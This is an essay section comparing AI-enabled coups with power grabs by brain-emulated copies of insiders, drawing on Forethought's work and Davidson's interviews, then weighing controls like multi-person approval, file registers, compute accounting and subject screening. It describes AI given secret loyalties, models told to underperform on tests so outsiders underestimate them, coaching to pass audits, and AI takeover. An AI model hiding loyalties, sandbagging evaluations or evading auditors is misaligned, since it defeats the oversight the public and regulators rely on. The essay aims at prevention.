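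## Comparison with insider power grabs at AI developers

Copies of an insider would still depend on soldiers, officials and factory workers, any of whom could refuse to help. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from the Oxford research centre Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar point out that even dictators depend on people to fight for them, run their ministries and keep the economy going. Power stays spread out because all those people can withhold their help. The report argues that sufficiently capable AI could replace them, and that a leader with an obedient AI workforce might then take over a country, even an established democracy, with hardly any human support.

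Davidson makes a similar point about whole countries in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. Countries that compete with each other have had a reason to keep their citizens healthy and give them some power, but AI would take that reason away.

The AI in the argument beats the best human experts at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and breaking into computers, and it can run robots that do the work of soldiers and labourers. If it used computing power as efficiently as a human brain does, a company could probably afford millions or billions of copies by 2030, all working around the clock.

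### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

An AI workforce has singular loyalty if it openly serves one leader or a small group. Forethought doesn't expect this to happen by default, since many people will want AI to follow the law as well. But leaders have the authority to push for it, and it is hard to specify what an AI should do instead. In one scenario, an AI company builds a system to replace its senior engineers and trains it to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want ethical limits too, but managers say these would harm productivity. The system will therefore do unethical but legal things, which might include planting a hidden loyalty in its successor. In another scenario, an army hurriedly buys robots that must obey both the law and the head of state, but nobody has settled which takes priority if they conflict.

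An AI with a secret loyalty appears to serve the public or its users while working for somebody else. Planting a secret loyalty unnoticed in a leading model was very difficult when the report came out, because it took a lot of technical work. It becomes easier as AI takes over the research. A chief executive could tell obedient AI systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. That generation would do the same to the one after it, and so on until the loyalty reached the systems that run an army's weapons. Outside auditors might miss it because their own AI was weaker or because the company hadn't shown them its training data.

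Exclusive access means that a few people can use capabilities nobody else has. Some of this exclusivity would come from having fewer AI projects, since training costs are rising, the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead, and a government might merge the leading projects for security.

Forethought worries more about concentration within a project, which bears most directly on insiders. When the report appeared, many employees could use their company's strongest models with few safeguards. Companies will probably restrict access as models become more dangerous, but a chief executive could demand an exemption citing productivity, and a head of state could do so citing national security. Meanwhile, AI would replace the researchers who had needed access to do their jobs. The same leaders would also influence how much computing power each team received. Eventually a handful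 of executives might direct the entire research workforce, and they could order a secretly loyal model to do badly in tests so that outsiders underestimated it.

One of the report's scenarios combines all of this. In 2030 the American government puts its AI research into a single project led by Dr Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him. He then has this AI make every later system secretly loyal to him. Outside testers can't detect the loyalty because nobody else has AI advanced enough to find it. The army deploys drones and tanks that depend on these systems. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves orders combat robots to surround the White House.

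Reeves never needs to be scanned, and he wouldn't strictly need the army to adopt his systems. A plotter with much better AI than everyone else might hack into military robots or secretly build a private force of drones. Forethought notes that a few battalions have sometimes been enough for a coup.

### Davidson's estimate and the objections to it

In the AXRP interview, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10 per cent, and the chance of a takeover by AI itself at about the same. He called the number "very made up". He thinks it fairly likely that very few companies will build the strongest systems, that little will constrain their chief executives, and that those executives will want a bit more influence. He thinks it less likely that an executive would decide on something as egregious as a secret loyalty, and that the plan would then work. If those two steps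 each had a 40 per cent chance, the result would be 16 per cent. Davidson also wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or a head of state.

The show notes to another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, give the same 10 per cent over 30 years. The figure mainly shows how seriously Davidson takes the danger. An equivalent figure for copied insiders over the same period should be much lower, because somebody would first have to build a working emulation.

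Davidson raises two technical difficulties for a coup by a company. A head of state can demand loyal AI in public, but a company has to hide the loyalty it builds in. If anyone has kept the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), a tester with a better method could expose that loyalty five years later. He also doubts that one general model would run an army directly. Hundreds of specialised systems would control different equipment, and contractors would review the designs, so it may be too hard to build the same hidden loyalty into all of them. But he thinks a coup could still succeed if a tenth of the systems were loyal to the plotter and the rest did nothing in a crisis.

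Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, raised a different objection. An executive who succeeded in planting a secret loyalty would have shown that an AI can hide its aims from testers. The AI might also be hiding other aims from the executive, and might keep the power it was supposed to hand over. Filan thought that even a one in 20 chance of this should deter someone who already has a comfortable life.

Davidson answered that being able to deceive is different from wanting to. The company could coach its AI to pass outsiders' tests while withholding its own, better tests. A test the AI has been coached for is far easier to pass than an unseen one, so he expects planted loyalties to become feasible before AI can scheme unaided. Filan pointed out that a plotter would also have to deploy the AI in the army quickly, which is dangerous if its loyalty is in doubt. Davidson accepted this as a real deterrent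 for executives who worry about misalignment (AI having aims its makers didn't intend). He wasn't sure how many would, because he already expects companies to deploy their AI everywhere.

The objection gives plotters a reason to hesitate, but it does little to reassure anyone else, because a plotter who is wrong about the AI may still overthrow the government and then lose control of the country to the AI. Forethought expects that such coups might well succeed for a time.

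Work to prevent human coups might do harm if a dictator would be less bad than rogue AI and would end the race that makes rogue AI likely. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* leans towards ranking the human takeover as worse. People willing to seize power are more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits, meaning narcissism, manipulativeness and psychopathy. They may also be vengeful or sadistic, which seems less likely of AI. A caveat in the essay is that an AI takeover would suggest that attempts to give AI good aims had completely failed, which makes the comparison closer than it first looks. Even if a dictator would be less bad, there is reason to doubt that a coup would prevent rogue AI. The plotter would rely on AI for nearly everything, with few willing humans left to check it, and other countries might still be racing.

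Filan also asked why everyone else wouldn't use their own AI to stop the plotter. Davidson agreed that the plotter needs some advantage over them, which could be better AI or the formal authority to decide whom the government's AI obeys. Copied insiders at a private company would have only a technological advantage, which would last as long as their lead.

The insiders Forethought worries about most in its report work at frontier AI companies. Forethought says on its website that it is advising staff there on reducing some of these risks.

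### Copies in place of AI

Each of Forethought's risk factors has a counterpart in emulation.

| Risk factor | With AI systems | With copies of an insider |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | A leader orders staff to build AI that obeys the leader | The copies start with the insider's aims, including any wish to be in charge |
| Secret loyalty | Somebody has to plant it and hide the traces | The copies keep whatever secrets the insider was keeping |
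| Exclusive access | A few people control the strongest models | A few people control the saved states and the chips to run them |

The two cases differ most in how a secret loyalty could be detected. To plant one in an AI model, someone has to prepare training data, alter code or change the weights, and Forethought wants auditors to look for traces of this work. A copied insider's secret loyalty would leave no such traces, because the insider already had it when the project scanned their brain. The file would be a faithful recording, so a check for tampering would find nothing wrong. Auditors would have to find out what the insider wanted, which employers and security services have always found difficult.

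This also changes which jobs matter. Davidson thinks the staff at an AI company best placed to plant a loyalty are those who do a model's final training, especially if they can see the tests it will have to pass. In an emulation project, nobody has to plant a loyalty, so the important jobs are choosing the subject and looking after the files.

Filan's objection is also much weaker here. An insider who relies on AI has to trust a mind that training has shaped in ways nobody fully understands, whereas one who relies on copies has to judge whether they themselves would stay committed to the plan in a copy's position. They may well not, since copies could drift or compete for the top job, but the insider has a lifetime of evidence to judge from. This advantage shrinks if the emulation is imperfect. A project that lacked data on how neurons learn might train part of the model until it performed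 well. The copy would then be partly an AI system, and the insider would again have to trust a mind shaped by training.

Forethought describes people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders as a crucial check on power throughout history, and fears that AI will remove it. Copying a person preserves that reluctance at the strength it had when they were scanned. An insider who has decided on a coup has already overcome any scruples, so the copies have too. But if an official started a thousand copies of someone else, such as an officer who took the constitution seriously, all of them would be likely to refuse the same order. Each could also be fairly sure that the others would refuse, which soldiers in a coup usually can't know.

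Copying one person has a drawback even if that person is honest. Filan worried that AI which always obeyed the law might make countries too rigid, since the United States began with an illegal secession. Davidson agreed that a state which automates its army will have decided in advance, perhaps without noticing, whom the army will support in a constitutional crisis. A force of many different people leaves that choice undecided, but if a thousand copies of a single officer filled the key posts, that officer's opinion would probably determine whom the army supported.

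A copy would also have interests of its own, and might expose the plot to protect them. It could do so more safely if the law treated copies as people. But legal rights could also help a plotter, because they would make it harder for the project to discover a plot by itself. A project can pause an AI model whenever it likes, examine its internals and put it through thousands of staged temptations without asking. If it did the same to a copy with legal rights, a judge might consider this imprisonment, an unlawful search and cruelty.

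The technical remedy Forethought puts first is training AI models to refuse to help with coups, which has no good equivalent for emulations. This training adjusts a model's weights until it behaves as its makers want. Engineers could in principle adjust an emulation's synapses in the same way, but the result would no longer be a faithful copy. A project that had copied a brain without understanding it also wouldn't know what else it had changed. AI companies have given their own staff "helpful-only" models, which have few safeguards. Every emulation would start out much like these models, with the person's own character as its only built-in restraint.

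In most other respects AI is a much better tool for seizing power. The AI in Forethought's argument outperforms every human expert, while an emulation is only as good a strategist as the person copied. AI can also be run in larger numbers, because an emulation has to compute the brain's biology along with its thinking. By the estimates given earlier, all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2026 could run only about 2,000 emulations, far too few to replace an army or a civil service.

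Filan asked Davidson why arms manufacturers don't stage coups. Davidson replied that they have no soldiers, and that several competing companies supply any army. He thinks AI could change both. Small-scale emulation would change neither, so a copied insider would still face the same obstacles as an arms manufacturer.

### If strong AI comes first

AI workers are already common inside the companies that make them. Anthropic, a leading developer, reported about 30,000 AI agents running at a time in its September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development. An agent is a program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. By the LessWrong estimate given earlier, one emulation would need as much hardware as 1,250 to 2,500 AI instances. If each agent needs about as much computing as one instance, the hardware for 30,000 agents would run only 12 to 24 emulations.

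Judging by these figures, AI seems likely to make self-copying unnecessary. An executive who can direct tens of thousands of agents, and perhaps millions later, gains little from 20 duplicates that take up the same hardware. AI also requires no scanner, no year in an imaging queue and no one's death. This argument seems right for the typical plotter, and it is the best reason to regard copied insiders as a smaller danger than the one Forethought describes.

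Some plotters might still want copies. If AI models reliably refused to help with coups, and independent reviewers read the records of what each executive had asked for, an insider would need workers that nobody had trained to refuse, such as copies. Good AI safeguards could therefore make emulation more attractive to plotters, unless the project watched its copies as closely as its AI models.

An insider might also want trusted copies to supervise the AI. Reading one minute of notes from each of 30,000 agents would take a person 500 hours, whereas 20 copies running at five times human speed could finish in five hours. The insider could use fewer resources by having some agents check the others, but that fails if all the agents share the same hidden aim. Combining AI with copies might be more dangerous than using either alone, because the AI would supply the numbers and expertise while a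 dozen copies replaced the human managers who might have objected. The insider would still have to get past any safeguards on the AI.

AI could also make emulation arrive suddenly. Much of the remaining work is correcting brain maps, fitting models of neurons and writing efficient software, which automated researchers might do quickly. Emulation that had seemed decades away could then be a year or two away, but only for the few companies or governments with the strongest AI. They would already own the chips, so they could start many copies at once. The executives who controlled the AI would also decide whom the project scanned, and fewer human scientists would be there to object because AI had taken over their jobs.

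The project would still have to build scanning equipment and prepare a brain, which would slow this down and give suppliers and regulators some chance to notice. More importantly, an executive whose AI was good enough to deliver emulation in a year could probably use that AI to seize power directly, and sooner. Sudden emulation would therefore add fairly little to the chance of a coup.

Emulation might do more to prolong the resulting regime. Forethought fears that coup leaders could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. Such a leader would still grow old, and would have to trust the AI to keep interpreting those goals correctly. A leader with a saved state could hand power to a copy that remembered winning it. Dictatorships often run into trouble when the dictator dies, and emulation might remove that opportunity for change, provided the copies did not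 fight over the succession.

Emulation might also extend the front-runner's lead over other AI projects. Forethought lists several ways a leading project could make a temporary advantage last, such as buying more chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors or sabotaging them. Copying its own staff could be another. Once AI does most of the research, the slowest steps may be those that people insist on doing themselves, such as setting priorities and deciding whether a new model is safe. A project that emulated its managers and safety staff at a speed factor of 5 could get two and a half years of work from them during a six-month lead. It could use that time to proceed carefully, or to move so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

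The advantage has limits. A rival could keep pace by skipping the human review, at some risk to everyone. The copies would also take chips away from AI research, since 20 emulations would displace 25,000 to 50,000 AI instances. A project would accept that loss only if a shortage of human judgement was holding it back. An insider could still offer a respectable reason for being copied by arguing, perhaps correctly, that the project needs more oversight of its AI.

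### Emulation as a safer course than AI

Some researchers are interested in emulation because they fear AI. Salamon's talk, for example, presented emulation as a platform for creating safe AI. Nobody has worked out how to give a machine human values reliably, but a faithful copy of a decent person would have them from the start. Fast copies of good researchers might solve AI alignment, or keep dangerous AI in check until somebody else did.

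A serious objection is that a project can't reach a whole emulation without first producing partial ones. Good models of single neurons, pieces of cortex or the brain's learning rules would come well before a complete person. AI companies could use these models immediately, since their systems wouldn't need to resemble anyone. The emulation project might then speed up the AI it was trying to forestall. Leaving out the learning rules would reduce the danger but make the emulation useless for research. The project could instead keep everything secret until the whole emulation worked, but secrecy would be hard to maintain with so many people and so much equipment, and it would also benefit a dishonest insider.

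Emulation may also arrive too late to help people avoid dangerous AI. Forethought reported in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within 5 or 10 years, while emulation will probably take decades without AI's help. Emulation could come first only if governments hold AI back for a long time, or if somebody uses limited AI to finish emulation and then stops developing AI. Either is possible, but relying on them weakens the case that emulation is the safer course.

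If a government or a wealthy funder tried it anyway, the choice of the first subject would become urgent. The case for safety would rest almost entirely on that person's values, and the project could not retrain the person if it had chosen badly. To stop everyone else from building dangerous AI, the copies would also need much of what a coup requires: a secure lead, enormous computing power and some way of overruling governments that disagreed. They would then have to give all this up when the danger had passed. Even a well-meaning subject might change after years of subjective time in that position. If Forethought is right about people willing to seize such power, those who are eager for it are also more likely than most to misuse it.

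A brain emulation project would probably begin in a hurry, while AI was improving quickly and the project's supporters were convinced that every month mattered. Forethought expects scrutiny of AI to weaken in a crisis, and scrutiny of emulation probably would too. If the project didn't choose whom to copy first until its scanner was ready, it might take whoever was in the building, willing to die and already cleared to know about the work. That person would usually be an insider.

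## Controls on scanning, copying and computing inside the project

Even a project in that much of a hurry could limit what one person can do with its scanner, files and machines. Most of the controls are ordinary, such as requiring several signatures or keeping an inventory. Forethought recommends many of them to AI companies, and they carry over to emulation with some changes. Hanson, writing about emulation itself, suggested preventing revolts with hardware that can track and disable a copy. The rest are inferences from how copying would work.

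### Two systems that already share control

The US Air Force tries never to leave anyone alone with a nuclear weapon. Its *Nuclear Surety Tamper Control and Detection Programs* (2013) requires units to mark out "no-lone zones" where at least two authorised people must be present during any task. Both must be certified as reliable and know the task well enough to notice promptly if the other does something wrong. The guard who controls the entrance can't count as the second person inside. Units must report a violation whenever a lone person had the opportunity to tamper, even if nothing happened. The layout of missile silos also helps to enforce the rule, because launching takes two keys set too far apart for one person to turn, according to The President and the Bomb's *Two-man rule*.

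The internet's root key is a closer match, because it is also a file that unauthorised people must not obtain. The domain name system translates website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The root key, a cryptographic key at the top of this system, lets software check that nobody has altered the answers. An affiliate of ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, keeps the key in tamper-resistant devices at two secure sites.

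ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) requires at least seven people in four roles to use the root zone's key-signing key. An administrator and a witness open the safe room, and two controllers open the safes. Three of seven "crypto officers" then use their own physical keys to reach the material that activates the device that holds the signing key. Nobody may hold more than one role. According to IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies*, they usually meet four times a year, with outside auditors present and a live video stream.

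ICANN calculates that if one in 20 of these people were dishonest, the chance of finding a full set willing to collude would be below one in a million. This calculation treats the people as independent, which copies are not. If copies of one person filled all seven places, they would all be honest or all be dishonest, and the chance of collusion would be one in 20. An emulation project that borrowed this system would therefore also need to count all copies of the same original as one person.

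In February 2020 the root key's safeguards kept out the people entitled to use it. The day before a ceremony, staff doing routine maintenance found a fault in one of the safes, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). APNIC's *Drilling for the KSK* (2020) explains that a lock had failed while staff were trying to replace it. The ceremony required at least three crypto officers, who travel from all over the world with their keys, usually for two days. Workers drilled the safe open, and Kim Davies, who runs the ICANN affiliate, announced that the delayed ceremony could go ahead. The fault didn't expose the key or interrupt the service.

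A similar fault at an emulation project could be more serious if it prevented staff from stopping a copy. It would make sense to require several people to start a copy but only one to pause it. Pausing by mistake would waste some time but do little other harm, because the project could save the copy's state and resume it later.

### Several approvals for each scan and each copy

Forethought suggests that AI companies could require several people to approve any use of a model that lacks safeguards. Emulations would also lack such safeguards, so the same precaution seems at least as justified for them.

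Approving scans this way would cause little delay, since a project that takes a year or more to image a brain can wait a week for signatures. The approvers would have to confirm the identity of the person about to be scanned, not just the method of selection, because Venter had his own genome sequenced at Celera even though the company's advisers had approved a selection method.

Approving copies would be more work. Suppose the project replaces 20 copies every day, and three approvers each spend five minutes on every new one. That takes 1,825 hours a year, about one full-time job. Replacing 2,000 copies a day would take about a hundred full-time approvers, and most of them would probably stop reading the requests carefully.

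The root key's operators avoid this problem by using the key only to approve other keys. A separate company, Verisign, holds the keys for everyday use. According to CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies* (2023), Verisign prepares its request a month or two before each ceremony, and each ceremony normally covers three months of signing. An emulation project could similarly have a large group meet every quarter to approve, say, 20 copies of a named engineer at a speed factor of 5 for a particular piece of research. Two operators on duty could then start individual copies within that limit.

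Shared approval would stop an engineer from quietly starting unapproved copies. It would do much less to stop approved copies from spending part of their time on a plot, which is probably the easiest way for an insider to begin. To catch this, the second person would have to understand the copies' work and keep up with it, as the Air Force expects of its teams. Few people could follow the work of a copied engineer running at five times human speed.

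### Separating scanning, running and storage

Approvals are more effective if the people who give them can't also carry out the work. Forethought recommends dividing AI development among teams so that nobody can influence every stage. The root key's operators also divide roles. People who share control of the main key may not share control of the everyday keys, and auditors may not help control either. The US Department of Defense separates knowledge from access. People cleared for Sigma 14, a restricted category of nuclear weapons information, may not join a two-person team that could get access to a weapon.

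An emulation project could have one team run the scanner, a second store the brain files in encrypted form, and a third operate the computers. An operator would then need the storage team's help to run somebody else's file, and a storage worker who took a file would have no computer to run it on. This separation would be especially useful against an insider who wanted to use copies of a colleague without being scanned themselves.

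Keeping the teams separate would hinder the project most while it was still trying to make its first emulation work. Engineers would need to move back and forth between the scan, the model and the test runs, perhaps many times a day. The field is also small, so the project might have only a few people able to do each job. The project could separate the teams loosely at first and more strictly once it was close to success, but it may not know beforehand which test run will produce a working person.

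Copying could also undo the separation between teams without anyone noticing. Suppose the project copies its best systems engineer and the copies take jobs in all three teams. The organisation chart would look the same, but one person's motives would affect every stage. Keeping all copies of one person in the same team would prevent this, though the project would lose some of the flexibility that made copying attractive.

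### A register of saved states and copies

A register would list every saved state, along with whose brain it came from, which earlier file it descended from and who approved it. For each copy, it would record the file used, the machine, the speed, and the start and stop times. Managers could then see if one person's copies were becoming a large share of the workforce.

Forethought proposes something similar for AI models. Immediately after training, the company would compute a digital fingerprint, a short string that changes if anyone alters the model's weights. It would keep the fingerprint in several safe places and regularly check the model against it. This would work well for a stored brain file but badly for a running emulation, whose fingerprint would keep changing as it thinks and learns. The project could confirm that a copy had started from an approved file, but not that nobody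 had interfered with it since.

A register also contains only what people enter in it. To make it binding, the project could set its computers to reject any brain file without a valid digital signature, and require several people to issue each signature jointly. This applies the root key principle to emulations, and is an inference rather than part of Forethought's advice. It wouldn't stop someone from stealing a file and running it on other computers. At first the thief would struggle to find the roughly 20,000 chips needed, but this would get easier as emulation became cheaper.

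The people who run the copies shouldn't keep the register. The Air Force separates duties this way for tamper-evident seals, with one group storing and counting them and another installing them. The root key's operators keep their logs offline and store a second set at another site, according to IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator DPS November 2020* (2020). They review the logs after each ceremony and archive them for at least ten years.

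A register would be easy to maintain but dangerous if misused. A plotter could use it to find out where every copy was running and which files to load, and a manager could use it to identify which copies to threaten. The project would need to limit who could read it as well as who could change it.

### Accounting for computing

An unregistered copy would still use hardware, so the project could compare the computing its machines did with what its approved copies should have needed, and investigate any difference. Forethought similarly wants AI projects to share information about how they use computing power, and suggests requiring more approvals for the largest jobs.

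How many copies could escape notice depends on the size of the facility and the accuracy of its accounts:

hidden copies at human speed = capacity in human-speed emulations × accounting error

A facility that can run 10,000 human-speed emulations and accounts for its computing to within 1 per cent could miss 100 copies. If the computing a copy needs rises in proportion to its speed, the facility could instead miss one copy running at 100 times human speed. Either way, an insider would get 100 years of work in one calendar year without the accounts showing anything unusual.

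| Capacity in human-speed emulations | Most copies a 1 per cent error could hide | Largest error that would hide no more than one copy |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | None | 2 per cent |
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.05 per cent |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.01 per cent |

On the estimates given earlier, a data centre with a million of today's chips could hold 50 emulations, so a 1 per cent error in accounting for the chips' use would be too small to hide one. Accounting would therefore be most effective in the early years, when each emulation needed a lot of computing and a lead might matter most. It would need to become more accurate as emulations came to need less computing.

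If memory is the main limit, the project also has to record how fast each emulation runs. An emulation running five times as fast as a person may need almost no extra hardware, so the same 1 per cent error could hide 100 copies doing the work of 500 people. The project would also have to check its accounts often. One per cent of a month is about seven hours, so someone could misuse the entire facility for that long without it showing in a monthly total.

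Even perfect accounts wouldn't show how much time approved copies waste or steal. If 1,000 approved copies each spent a tenth of their time on a plot, the plot would have the equivalent of 100 full-time workers. The accounts would also have to list emulations separately from any AI systems on the same machines, because a total for electricity or chip time doesn't distinguish between them.

Metering computers is fairly cheap, but investigating discrepancies would take time, and most would turn out to be failed jobs or forgotten tests. Forethought recommends that AI companies appoint a team to try to defeat their safeguards under realistic conditions. An emulation project could test its metering this way by having such a team secretly run a dummy program as demanding as an emulation and seeing how long it took anyone to notice.

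### Limits on speed and numbers

The project could also limit how many copies of one person it ran and how fast they ran. Forethought makes related suggestions for AI, including that no single person should command too many autonomous weapons and that no team should have far more computing power than the others. The limits on copies are an inference from those suggestions and from the fact that more copies, running faster, can do more work.

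Limits on the number and speed of copies would make supervision more practical. Twenty copies running at five times human speed produce 100 hours of activity every hour, so watching all of it would take 100 people. At human speed, it would take 20. The limit should apply to the number of copies multiplied by their speed, because a limit on only one would let an insider increase the other.

Slowing a copy from five times human speed to human speed would raise the cost of an hour of its work from $8,000 to $40,000, on the earlier estimates. Limiting the number of copies of each person would push the project to scan more people. As long as scanning kills the person scanned, that is a strong ethical objection to a very low limit.

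Even a strict limit would not prevent some plots. As suggested earlier, twenty copies might be enough to supervise a large AI workforce, and a project that allowed fewer would have little reason to pursue emulation. Limits are also easier to relax than a separation of teams. Abolishing the storage team means reorganising the company, while a manager who wants faster copies only has to change a number and can justify it by pointing to a rival that is catching up. Building the speed limit into the hardware would at least make the change slower and more visible.

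### Four kinds of insider

These controls protect against some insiders much better than others. The ratings below are judgements about how the controls would work together, since nobody has tried them on emulations.

| Control | Source of the idea | Lone engineer | Group of engineers | Chief executive | Officials with legal authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several approvals | Forethought, for AI | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
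| Separate roles | Forethought, for AI | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Register | Forethought's fingerprints, Hanson's tracking hardware, inference | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Computing accounts | Forethought, for AI; error estimates inferred | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Speed and number limits | Inference | Moderate | Moderate | Weak | Weak |

A lone engineer would need somebody else's approval, a file from another team, a machine that accepted it and a gap in the accounts. Getting all of these without help would be very hard. The engineer's best chance would be to have copies approved for real work and rely on them to plot in their spare time.

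A group of engineers could supply the missing approvals for each other. If each of three approvers independently had a one in 20 chance of being dishonest, the chance that all three were would be one in 8,000. But their dishonesty may not be independent, because they may be friends, share a cause, or work for a project that selected them for loyalty. Forethought similarly notes that code review fails if the code's writer and approver are conspiring. Drawing approvers from different teams and replacing them regularly would help. The root key's crypto officers, for example, serve limited terms.

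The chief executive may be able to get around these controls without breaking any rules. The approvers, the storage team and the people who keep the accounts may all work for the executive, who can replace them, merge their teams or raise the speed limit. The executive could also declare an emergency. The Air Force allows exceptions to its two-person rule when people or weapons are in immediate danger, and the root key's managers can approve departures from normal procedure after a disaster. A committee drawn from ICANN and its affiliate can change the root key's rules, decide for itself which changes are important, and make urgent ones take effect at once. Such exceptions are sensible when a fire or a broken lock could stop an essential service, but at an emulation project the person who declares the emergency might be the one who wants more copies.

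Forethought says that security at AI companies must hold against even the most senior executives, but accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of the safeguards. It still expects the safeguards to reduce the risk, because leaders will find it harder to justify removing ones that hardly slow the work, and some may consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity appears. This is a reasonable hope with an executive who might be tempted later, but less so with one who already has a plan.

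The root key offers a partial remedy, because its crypto officers come from outside ICANN's staff. An ICANN executive could order employees to drill open a safe, but would still need three of those officers to use the key in the normal way. An emulation project could likewise require some approvals to come from people the chief executive can't dismiss. The executive could try to bypass them, but that would be much harder to pass off as an ordinary management decision.

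That remedy works less well against officials, who may also have legal power over the outsiders. The nuclear rules were never meant to stop a valid order from above. The Department of Defense's *DoD Nuclear Weapon System Safety Program Manual* (2014) aims to prevent deliberate launches "except upon execution of emergency war orders or when directed by competent authority". Each of the two officers in a silo can stop the other from launching alone, but both are expected to turn their keys when a valid order arrives.

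If a government took over an emulation project, its officials could become the competent authority. They could order approvers to sign, replace those who refused and classify the register. Copies made on their orders would then be approved and correctly recorded, with every hour of computing accounted for. An approver who thought the orders were unlawful could refuse and be dismissed, or try to tell someone outside the project who had the power to intervene.

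## Choosing the first subjects, outside audit and whistleblowing

Outsiders could help decide whose brain the project scans, well before any worried employee contacts them. Shulman ended his 2010 paper by suggesting that people might do best to steer the character of early emulations through "careful selection, testing, and cultivation". He didn't explain how a project should select anyone.

### Screening for character

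Feygin, Morris and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Uploading Brain into Computer*, set out a procedure for choosing the first subjects. They liken the choice to deciding what sort of god people would like to have, and they would not leave it to a popular vote. The project would advertise as widely as it could for volunteers aged 21 to 65, and ask each for basic facts and a short essay. Those who met the basic requirements would take personality, values and intelligence tests long and tedious enough to put off the half-hearted. The finalists would then live with each other and the researchers for as long as the project could manage, so that the researchers could see how they behaved and they would have time to change their minds.

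Feygin and colleagues' ideal subject is happy, compassionate and averse to conflict, and has little interest in power. The project would exclude people with certain diagnoses, such as antisocial or narcissistic personality disorder, and anyone convicted of a violent crime. It would also exclude its own researchers and their immediate families. Feygin and colleagues take this last rule from the Human Genome Project, which, they report, barred staff at participating laboratories from donating DNA. They argue that colleagues would feel pressure to volunteer, and that researchers could not stay objective about an emulation of a friend or relative.

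Excluding people connected with the project would stop an engineer from going first, although preventing a power grab is not a stated reason for the rule. It would not clearly stop a chief executive from putting forward friends or political allies. It would also rule out the project's own engineers, who would make the most useful copies. Under the paper's proposal, the first subject should have experience in AI research, and a whole team of AI safety researchers would be better. In a small field, there might not be many people who have that experience, have no connection with the project and are willing to be scanned.

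Althaus and Baumann (2020), in *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, also want projects to screen the first people they emulate. They think it could be disastrous for the long-term future if early emulations were based on someone manipulative, narcissistic, psychopathic or sadistic. But they doubt that present tests can reliably detect these traits. Most are interviews or questionnaires, and a clever candidate can lie. People usually get a diagnosis because they have severe problems or have committed a crime, while the most dangerous people have the charm and self-control to avoid both. If that is right, excluding people with certain diagnoses or convictions would mostly exclude the wrong people. Candidates would find it harder to keep up an act through months of shared living, but they would have an unusually strong incentive to try, and many dictators have successfully passed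 themselves off as selfless.

Screening works much less well if dangerous candidates can fake their way through it. Suppose, for illustration, that one candidate in 100 is dangerous, and a test rejects 90 per cent of the dangerous candidates and 10 per cent of the others. About one in 900 of those who pass will be dangerous. If the dangerous candidates can fake well enough that the test rejects only 20 per cent of them, about one in 112 of those who pass will be dangerous, which is hardly better than picking at random. Even without faking, the test rejects 11 harmless people for every dangerous one. An employer couldn't accept that, but a project that needs only a handful of subjects could if it had plenty of volunteers.

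Althaus and Baumann discuss two kinds of evidence that are harder to fake. One is what other people say, such as the interviews with former spouses, colleagues and neighbours in top-secret clearance checks. The other is brain imaging, which might eventually show that someone feels pleasure, or no distress, at another person's pain. An emulation project would know more about recording brains than anyone else, but the designers of such a test would still need examples of dangerous brains. The available examples come from diagnosed psychopaths, who differ from the people the designers most need to catch.

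Even an accurate assessment of someone's present character may not predict what they would do with great power. Althaus and Baumann cite research suggesting that malevolent traits are fairly stable over a lifetime, but that research covers people living ordinary lives, and no candidate has ever commanded a workforce of their own copies. They also concede that the evidence linking malevolent leaders to wider dangers such as war is fairly weak, and that historians may notice vices more readily in leaders who did great harm. A kind, honest person devoted to a cause could also pass every test for malevolence and still make the most loyal copies.

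A project could learn more after the scan by staging tests in which a copy appears to control something important. A plotter might use the same method. But if a copy fails, the project will already have spent years and billions on one brain, the subject will probably be dead, and the project's leaders will have strong reasons to call the result a false alarm. Rejecting a failed subject would be easier for them if they had several others in storage.

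### Who chooses the choosers

Whoever runs the tests gains considerable power. Althaus and Baumann warn that governments could use a test for malevolence to brand their opponents as psychopaths. An executive could use one to keep out rivals or anyone likely to object. The preference for passive, conflict-averse subjects would make it easier to exclude objectors, because people who dislike conflict may also dislike refusing orders.

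Feygin and colleagues want humanity to choose the first subjects "as a global community", but in their procedure the researchers observe the finalists and decide who fits. An outside panel would be more independent, but if the chief executive or the president appoints it, that person could still control who is chosen.

An emulation project could draw its subjects by lottery from everyone who passed the tests, so that nobody made the final choice. Althaus and Baumann point out that leaders chosen at random would be as likely to be malevolent as the general population, which may be better than a contest that favours the ruthless. Celera's procedure for choosing a donor was supposed to work much like this lottery, but Venter got round it, so outsiders would have to hold the draw in public and check whose brain went into the scanner. A lottery would still not settle who sets the tests.

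### Several people at once

A project that can't be sure of anyone's character could scan several people with different loyalties instead of relying on one. It could start all the emulations on the same day, with equal shares of computing power, so that none has a lead over the others.

The first subjects would need to have substantially different loyalties. Five engineers from the same laboratory share an employer and many friends, and probably agree about who ought to win. It would be better if groups that already distrust each other, such as a company, the main political parties and an allied government, each named one subject. Nobody would then have to find a neutral panel, since each group would look after its own interests. But each group might send its most loyal supporter instead of its wisest.

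Starting the emulations together would be expensive. On davidad's estimate, about $3 billion of X-ray equipment could image one brain in ten years, so five brains would take 50 years with the same equipment, or ten years with about $15 billion of it. With present methods, all five subjects would also die. Unless the scans finished together, the project would have to leave the first file unused until the last was ready, and the group that had named the first subject would be tempted to start early. Keeping the files in a store that opens only when every group agrees would help, much like the safes that the root key's operators use.

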